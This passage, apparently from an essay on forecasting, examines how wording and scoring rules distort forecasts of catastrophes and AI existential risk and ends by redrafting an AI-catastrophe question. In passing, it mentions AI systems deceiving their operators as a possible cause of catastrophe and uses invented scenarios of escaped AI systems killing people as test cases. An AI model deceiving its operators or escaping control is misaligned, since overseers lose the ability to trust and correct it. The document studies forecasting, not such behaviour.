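| Date | Open since October 2018 | June to October 2022 |
| Incentive | No payment | Bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting others' forecasts |
| Measure | Net decline in population | Attributed deaths |

The clearest difference in wording is the measure, but that alone should make the Metaculus forecast lower, when it is actually higher, because a net decline of 10% usually takes more deaths. A collapse in births or extremely low fertility could cause the decline with fewer deaths, but these don't seem likely enough to add 15 or 26 points.

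Differences between the forecasters are a much more likely explanation than wording. XPT experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same months under the same rules, and their medians still differed by a factor of two. Selection probably contributed to that gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement pays unusual attention to extinction risks. Half of the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Metaculus attracts a different group of forecasters, whom nobody selects.

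The date may matter too, because the XPT ended just before ChatGPT appeared. The Metaculus forecast is also a weaker measurement. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes a forecaster called Linch, who complained that nobody has an incentive to do well on such questions and that the feedback is terrible. Linch thought that one of his own comments had arguably changed the crowd's estimate by about 10%. Some people may also enter numbers they don't believe. With so many differences, the gap between 35% and 9% is not evidence about the effect of wording.

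Two other studies asked different people nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general question from the AI researchers' survey for an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the danger, answered more than two years later, and picked a range instead of writing a number. The Harvard version also added "unimpeded" in parentheses. If respondents took this to mean that nobody would slow AI down, they were answering a conditional question. But one added word probably can't explain most of a roughly tenfold difference in medians.

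In the other study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 241 AI models answered the same general question as the researchers, word for word. The models' median was twice the researchers', and their answers varied much less. The middle 90% ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive.

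The models' prompt differed slightly, however. After the question, it described four possible causes in detail, from bioterrorism to AI systems that deceive their operators, and asked for the most likely one. The models read this before answering, so unpacking may have raised their estimates. They had probably also read the published surveys, since 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, polls or forecasters. An inexpensive experiment could test whether the list raised the estimates by giving half of the models the question without it.

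Comparisons over time have similar problems. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5%. A 2021 survey of people working on AI risk had a median of 30% for a broader outcome, a future far less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* thought it unlikely that the 2008 respondents saw extinction by 2100 as only a small part of the total risk, but nobody can check this because those respondents didn't answer the broader question.

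### A broader outcome and a thousand years

In the project on AI sceptics and concerned experts, the same 22 people answered two questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic ended the project with a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant with 20%. The second question covered a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and very low well-being. The median was 30% for sceptics and 40% for concerned participants.

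The gap shrank from about 20 points to 10, and the ratio fell from 167 to 1.3. The same people answered both questions, so differences between samples can't explain the change. But the second question covers more outcomes and a period about thirteen times as long, so it is a different question rather than a rewording of the first.

If the risk is constant, the longer period alone doesn't explain the answers. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% in a thousand years, far below their 30%, while the concerned group's 20% would grow to 94%, far above their 40%. Either the sceptics think most of the danger comes after 2100, or they think the additional outcomes are much more likely than extinction, or both. The concerned group seems to think humanity will be much safer if it survives this century.

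Other answers suggest that timing was a large part of the disagreement. Both groups gave AI around a 90% chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic with that view can give a tiny probability for this century and a large one for the millennium without inconsistency.

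Some of the agreement could still be an illusion. People who don't distinguish clearly between three months and six may be even less precise about a thousand years, and may answer "30%" only because they think anything could happen by then. It would have helped to ask about the broad set of outcomes by 2100, and about existential catastrophe alone over a thousand years. If the sceptics answered 0.5% to the first question and 25% to the second, the main disagreement would be about timing, whereas answers of 20% and 2% would mean it was about the definition of disaster.

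### A forecast as an average over readings

A vague question can have several readings, and a sensible forecaster who doesn't know which one the resolver will use has to allow for all of them. Let *w*ᵢ be the chance that the resolver uses reading *i*, and *p*ᵢ the chance of a yes under that reading. The forecast with the best expected score is

*F* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

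For the three readings of "10% in five years", a forecaster might have these numbers:

| Reading | Chance that the resolver uses it | Chance of yes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 20% | 14% | 2.8% |
| Attributed deaths | 50% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Net decline | 30% | 7% | 2.1% |
| **Forecast** | | | **9.9%** |

If the writer then adds that only a net decline counts, the forecast should fall to 7%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about wars or pandemics. Another forecaster might agree with every number in the third column but give the readings weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, which would make their forecast 12.1%. The two could spend a long time arguing about the state of the world when they disagree only about how to read the question.

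The average always lies between the lowest and the highest *p*ᵢ, which limits how much ambiguity can explain. No mixture of the three readings above could produce a forecast of 35%. Suppose a Metaculus forecaster gives 9% to the strict question but suspects it might only be about whether the world's population will start to shrink before 2100, which the UN considers about 80% likely. To reach 35%, the forecaster would have to give the loose reading a weight of 37%, which is hard to believe when the headline specifies both 10% and five years. Similarly, in the "1 in X" survey, confusion about the meaning of "extinction" can't turn 5% into 1 in 15 million unless extinction is almost impossible under some readings.

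In practice, many people settle on one reading without noticing the others, so they don't average across readings. This can make a group's median unstable. Suppose 55 out of 100 forecasters read a question strictly and answer 8%, and the other 45 read it loosely and answer 30%. The median is 8% and the mean is 17.9%. If a small change in wording leads six people to switch to the loose reading, the median rises to 30%, while the mean rises only to 19.2%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that medians were considerably more accurate than the typical individual on the XPT's short-range questions, but a median can't correct a misreading that most of the group shares.

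Readers can also misread a forecast. The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But the same answer could come from someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", who gives a majority verdict of rapid progress no chance, or from someone who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. After critics raised the problem in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* in November 2025, the Institute changed the report to match the question its panel had answered.

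## Loopholes forecasters use, and how to test a draft for them

Some forecasters understand a question but report a number they don't believe because the scoring rule rewards it. Clearer wording helps prevent honest misreadings, but it doesn't stop forecasters from exploiting a bad scoring rule.

Honest confusion about catastrophe questions is easy to find, but there is little evidence that people deliberately exploit them. That evidence comes mostly from comment threads where someone describes a trick or suspects others of using it, and from a few markets whose creators amended the rules after trading began.

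The better evidence comes from questions on other subjects. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a given week. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more, apparently to influence the count.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that one scoring rule rewarded dishonest forecasts. The rule multiplied each forecaster's Brier score by the share of the time the question was open in which they had taken part. Suppose a question is due to run for 100 days and someone takes part only in the first ten. If the event happens on day 10, the question closes and their participation is 100%, but if the question runs the full 100 days, it is 10%. An error therefore counts ten times as much if the event happens on day 10. Someone who believes the chance of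 that is 5% gets the best expected score by reporting 0.05/(0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 34%.

Forecasts on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand by April 2021 broadly fitted this incentive. But honest forecasts of such an event also fall as the deadline approaches, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone was gaming the score.

### When a catastrophe prevents scoring

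The main incentive problem with catastrophe questions is that the catastrophe may destroy the platform or kill the forecaster. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is *p*. The platform always scores the forecast if no catastrophe happens, but scores it with probability *s* if one does. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected penalty for reporting *q* is

−*ps* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

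This is smallest when

*q* = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10% and *s* is 20%, the best report is 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. For extinction, *s* is zero, so the best report is also zero. The rule's infinite penalty for a mistaken forecast of 0% makes no difference, because nobody would be left to apply it. The Brier score gives the same results.

Forecasters can gain by understating the risk of an event that would stop them from being paid, even if it would kill nobody. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm will pay for the answer only after the quarter ends, the employee does best by saying zero.

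Lehmann also points out that honest forecasting is still the best strategy if every outcome has the same chance of being scored. A platform that expected to score only 20% of catastrophes could therefore score a random 20% of the cases where no catastrophe happened. But it would have to know *s*, which differs between forecasters, and it could never score a question about extinction.

jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), a question on Metaculus, has about 1,700 forecasters and a current forecast of 1%. One commenter joked that the best strategy was to enter the lowest possible number. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster worried that some people took such advice seriously.

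Others on the forum replied that hardly anyone expects to benefit. One guessed that Metaculus had a 6% chance of existing in 2100, that a given user had a 1% chance of being alive, and that a surviving user had perhaps a 15% chance of still caring about the points. The chance of all three is about one in 10,000. In the example with *s* at 20%, reporting 2.2% instead of 10% reduces the expected penalty by about 0.045. Multiplying that by one in 10,000 gives a gain of less than 0.000005, so even a slight preference for accuracy should outweigh it.

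I find no sign of widespread shading in the lead Ragnarök forecast either.

If everyone who forecast 35% had shaded their answers with *s* at 20%, their honest forecast would be 0.35/(0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65), or about 73%, which is hard to believe. A drawback of the reply is that if the points are worth almost nothing, they also give forecasters almost no reason to be careful. The reply is also weaker for questions that end in 2030, when most forecasters expect to be alive.

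Betting markets have a similar problem. According to *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, the price at which a bettor breaks even is the probability of the event given that humanity doesn't go extinct first. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels every bet. The contract is worth 60 cents instead of 50, because three of the five rolls that count are winners. The essay describes the effect as usually small over a year. In its example, the prospect of extinction raises the value of a bet on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan from 9 cents to 9.27.

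A trader on Manifold's *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* suspected that the prices for nuclear and AI disasters were too low. The trader's reason was that a disaster of either kind that killed 100,000 people would quite likely kill billions, including many of the people who had bet on it.

The price of a bet on extinction doesn't fall to zero, partly because betting against extinction is also unattractive. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says that Manifold's markets on AI extinction trade "more like opinion polls", because people who bet correctly on extinction would be dead and people who bet against it could earn more elsewhere. If a bet against extinction by 2040 costs 96 cents and pays $1, the return is about 0.3% a year.

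### Rewarding predictions of other forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, people predict another group's forecast, so the organisers can pay the prizes within days, whatever happens in 2100.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Let *t* be the forecaster's own best estimate, *m* the forecast they expect from the other group, and *a* and *b* the weights they put on truth and prize. With squared errors, the best report is

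*f* = (*at* + *bm*) ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If the forecaster expects the others to be well informed and unbiased, *m* equals *t*, so the honest answer is best. But someone who believes 10%, expects the others to say 4%, and cares nine times as much about the prize should report 4.6%.

The method can also reward forecasters who do little work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious work. Once all three have settled on the same answer, nobody gains by changing it alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, and that careful work leads to the same number, they have to work hard too.

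The paper describes two further weaknesses. Friends on opposite teams can agree on their answers in advance, which organisers can discourage by keeping the teams anonymous. A forecaster may also ignore useful information that the other team probably lacks. Large teams reduce this risk because they are less likely to miss a fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. The person who finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

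In the main experiment, 1,284 people answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases later that month. The groups given reciprocal scoring and ordinary accuracy scoring had almost the same median error, and both did better than a control group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the ordinary scoring group.

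Lehmann notes that the participants were predicting a separate panel of superforecasters, not each other. So the experiment shows that people try harder when they have to match a trusted panel, but it doesn't test two teams that predict each other, or questions about remote catastrophes. Lehmann also describes a result that is more encouraging for catastrophe questions. In a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

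Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another team's forecast, can make the effects of bad wording worse. Suppose a careful reader sees that the fine print requires a net decline and puts the probability at 7%, but expects the other team to read only the headline and answer 14%. The careful reader then has an incentive to answer 14% too.

An alternative is to ask future experts what the right forecast would have been. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* relies on a planned poll of experts in 2100 about the probability that people should have given in 2023 to an AI catastrophe before 2075. One commenter objected that hindsight bias would be enormous, and that only people in a world without a catastrophe would answer the poll. If all the experts took their survival as evidence that the danger was small, a bettor today would do best by predicting a low number.

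### Betting on the letter of the rules

A forecaster can also profit from a gap between a question's headline and its resolution rules. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the market resolved no. A trader who foresaw this could have bet on no while expecting a launch. Most traders seem to have forecast the launch itself, so the price was informative about whether a launch would happen, but they lost money because of the confirmation rule.

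A catastrophe question that depends on one named source has the same gap, and a disaster could easily stop that source from publishing. Traders can also use such gaps after the event. PolymarketGuide describes "dispute hunting", in which people challenge an answer that is settled in practice, on the grounds that the official source hasn't yet updated its figures.

Some outcomes meet a question's resolution criteria without being the disaster its title describes. A Manifold question on human extinction before 2030 would resolve yes if everyone uploaded their minds, as would the XPT's extinction question. One Manifold participant pointed out that uploaded people who had bet yes could still collect their payouts.

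This loophole makes the scoring problem worse. Suppose a bettor gives 5% to an extinction that kills everyone and 0.5% to universal uploading. Only the uploads could collect on a bet on "human extinction", so its break-even price is 0.5/(0.5 + 94.5), or about 0.5%, which reflects the chance of mass uploading and leaves out the chance that everyone dies.

### When one answer leads to annulment

Metaculus warns that a question creates bad incentives if its only realistic outcomes are yes and annulment. An example is "Will an AI error bring two nuclear powers within an hour of war before 2050?" The question resolves yes if a government reveals such an incident. Otherwise, the resolver may annul the question because nobody can show that no such incident happened.

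Suppose a forecaster gives an 8% chance that such an incident becomes public, and expects the question to resolve no in only a tenth of the other cases. The best forecast is then 8/(8 + 9.2), or about 47%. Adding one sentence fixes this: "If no public evidence of such an incident exists by the end of 2051, the question resolves no." The forecast then measures the chance of an incident that becomes public, so the headline should include the words "that becomes public."

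Augur, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, lets traders buy a contract that pays if a question turns out to be invalid. A high price for this contract is a warning that the question's wording is faulty. But people can profit by writing faulty questions on purpose, and scammers did something similar on an early version of the site.

Traders who notice an ambiguity have a reason to keep quiet. One trader explained in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that the market creator answers requests for clarification publicly, so someone else may trade on the answer first. Another participant thought that a trader demanding annulment afterwards is a strong sign that the market shouldn't be annulled. Polymarket has given people a reason to speak up early by offering bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in its rules.

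### Rules that change after trading begins

Manifold's *What will the next world-wide crisis be?* received five clarifications from its creator in three days in November 2025. One established that only the first crisis to occur would resolve yes. Some traders had assumed that several could, and at one point the prices of the seven options added up to 170%. If exactly one option wins, a trader who buys one "no" share in each option at those prices pays 5.30 and is certain to receive 6. One trader reported doing "a tiny bit of arbitrage" of this kind.

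Another clarification concerned an AI that kills a person without being told to. The author decided that a death would count only if the AI acted on its own goals, not if it misunderstood an instruction, and compared the difference to that between murder and manslaughter. A trader objected that only the number of deaths should matter. The clarification changed the bet for anyone who had already bought that option expecting a fatal misunderstanding to count.

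The author also required the ten million deaths in the "other" option to come from a single cause. If a famine and an epidemic each killed six million people, "Nothing Ever Happens" might win. The site's automatic summary then applied the rule to "any crisis option", although the AI option requires only one death and the US debt default option requires none.

Everyone in this thread seems to have acted in good faith. The traders asked sensible questions, but the author answered them after people had placed their bets. Metaculus tries to clarify only questions that opened recently, or details that don't change the meaning much. If a question has a larger fault, it is fairer to close it to new forecasts, score it later under its original wording and open a corrected version.

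### The scenario test

A question writer can find many of these faults before publication by testing the draft on ten invented borderline futures, after privately noting the intended answer to each. At least five people who did not help write the question then resolve every case separately as yes, no or "can't tell". Ideally, each case contains only one difficulty, because if both the cause and the death toll are unclear, the writer can't tell which clause divided the readers.

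A simple measure of agreement is the share of pairs of readers who gave the same answer. If *n* readers take part and *n*ₖ of them choose answer *k*, it is

sum of *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) ÷ [*n*(*n* − 1)].

If five readers split four to one, 60% of the pairs of readers agree, and if they split three to two, 40% do. The writer rewrites the clause that caused each split, then tests the new version on fresh scenarios. If the readers all agree on an answer the writer didn't intend, the wording is clear but describes the wrong event. To find loopholes as well as confusion, the writer can ask one extra reader to argue for yes in every scenario and another to argue for no, as if they had bet money on those answers.

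AI models can do a cheap first round of testing. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used AI agents to write forecasting questions and reject ambiguous ones (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). Three copies of one model then resolved the remaining 1,499 questions, and did not all agree on 131. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on at least 100. Readers with different instructions or backgrounds are therefore more likely to expose a fault in a draft.

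The same model was poor at recognizing when a question couldn't be resolved. Its three copies would have annulled none of the questions, but a human expert who checked 100 of them found three that should have been annulled, all because a data source was unavailable. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions require annulment, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. Their uncertainty range is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the improvement may not be real. The questions also covered only a few months.

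Unanimity among a few readers doesn't prove that a question is clear. If a fifth of all readers would interpret a clause differently from the rest, there is still a 33% chance that a random sample of five will include none of them.

### A weak draft

The following draft starts from Tamay's lead question and adds AI as the cause:

> **Will AI kill at least 10% of humanity by 2100?** This question resolves yes if a catastrophe caused by AI reduces the world's population by at least 10% during any period of five years before 2100, according to the United Nations. Otherwise it resolves no.

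Suppose five readers test it in a world of 8.3 billion people with today's birth rates. Their answers here are invented.

| Scenario | Yes / no / can't tell | Pairs that agree | What divides the readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An escaped AI system releases a virus that kills 900 million in five years, but births limit the fall in population to 7% | 3 / 2 / 0 | 40% | "Kill" or "reduce" |
| A billion people freely upload their minds and let their bodies die | 2 / 2 / 1 | 20% | Chosen deaths |
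| An AI false alarm starts a nuclear war, and 1.5 billion people die | 3 / 1 / 1 | 30% | Indirect causes |
| War, a virus and an AI fault kill 1.5 billion, and any two would have been enough | 1 / 2 / 2 | 20% | Several causes |
| Terrorists use a working AI system to design a virus that kills 1.5 billion | 4 / 1 / 0 | 60% | Misuse |
| An escaped AI system kills 700 million people in 2098–2099 and 800 million in 2100–2101 | 1 / 4 / 0 | 60% | The deadline |
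| Two unrelated AI disasters within five years kill 750 million each | 3 / 2 / 0 | 40% | Adding up disasters |
| An escaped AI system kills 1.5 billion, and the United Nations no longer exists | 2 / 1 / 2 | 20% | A missing source |
| The United Nations reports a fall of 4%, but three independent teams find 15% | 2 / 3 / 0 | 40% | An unreliable source |
| The best estimate is just over 10%, with a one-in-three chance that the true figure is lower | 3 / 1 / 1 | 30% | Standard of proof |

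On average, only 36% of pairs agree.

Fixing one loophole can open another, so a draft needs more than one round of testing. For example, the writer might first define "caused by AI" as "would not have happened without AI". In the second round, the test case is a country that invades its neighbour for oil and uses AI to plan its supplies. The war kills 1.5 billion people. Some readers say AI caused the deaths because the army couldn't have fought without the software. Others disagree because the software worked as intended and the generals wanted the war. The next version of the definition therefore refers to the failure of a particular system.

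### The repaired question

> **Will the failure of an AI system help to kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, in a disaster that begins before 2100?** Forecasters give the probability that this happens, including cases where nobody would be left to record it. The disaster must cause excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without it, equal to at least 10% of the people alive at the start of some period of five years or less. The count includes children born during the period, but not births that never happen or people who freely let their bodies die after copying their minds into computers. A disaster begins on the day its death toll reaches 100,000, which must fall between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2099. Deaths after 31 December 2104 do not count. The toll combines deaths from events that made each other deadlier, but excludes deaths from unrelated events.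 An AI system is software that learned much of its behaviour from data. It fails if it makes an error or does something that the people using it, or responsible for it, did not want. Deliberate misuse of a working system is not a failure. The failure counts if, alone or together with some of the other causes, it was enough to reach the 10% threshold, and those other causes would not have been enough without it. It must also have added at least 100 million deaths to theirs. The resolver judges this by imagining that the system had worked properly, not that AI did not exist. The resolver uses figures from the United Nations, then the US Census Bureau, then surviving records, and may reject a source that is probably wrong, but must publish the reasons. It decides disputed facts by what is more likely than not, on the evidence available by 31 December 2109. The resolver is a panel of seven people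 who have not forecast on the question; the platform appoints them, and they decide by majority. If the platform has closed, the national science academies of Brazil, India and South Africa may appoint the panel, in that order. If no panel has ruled by 31 December 2110, the question resolves no. Each forecaster also predicts the median forecast of a separate group. The platform awards prizes for that prediction within a month, and gives no points for the final answer.

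The answer is now no for the uploads, the terrorists and the two unrelated disasters, and yes for the other seven scenarios, assuming the panel trusts the independent teams over the United Nations.

The panel still has to estimate how many people would have died if the AI system had worked, and two careful panels could disagree. The line between failure and misuse is also sometimes unclear. If terrorists ask for a virus that would kill one city and the system designs one that kills a billion people, the panel has to decide whether the extra deaths came from an error. An official who wants to know the total risk from AI also needs a second question about successful misuse, because this one excludes it.

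Forecasters are asked whether the disaster will happen, but the panel can confirm it only if the panel and some records survive. If the right forecast is 5% and two in five such disasters would go unconfirmed, the question will resolve yes only 3% of the time. Anyone who later checks the forecasts against the rulings has to allow for that gap. The prizes don't depend on the rulings, but they can still reward a mistake that both groups share.

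The panel may be the hardest part to arrange. Metaculus' *Question writing* rules reserve resolution for the site's administrators, so Metaculus would have to make an exception or appoint a Resolution Council. The three academies are only examples, and a writer would need their agreement before publishing the question.
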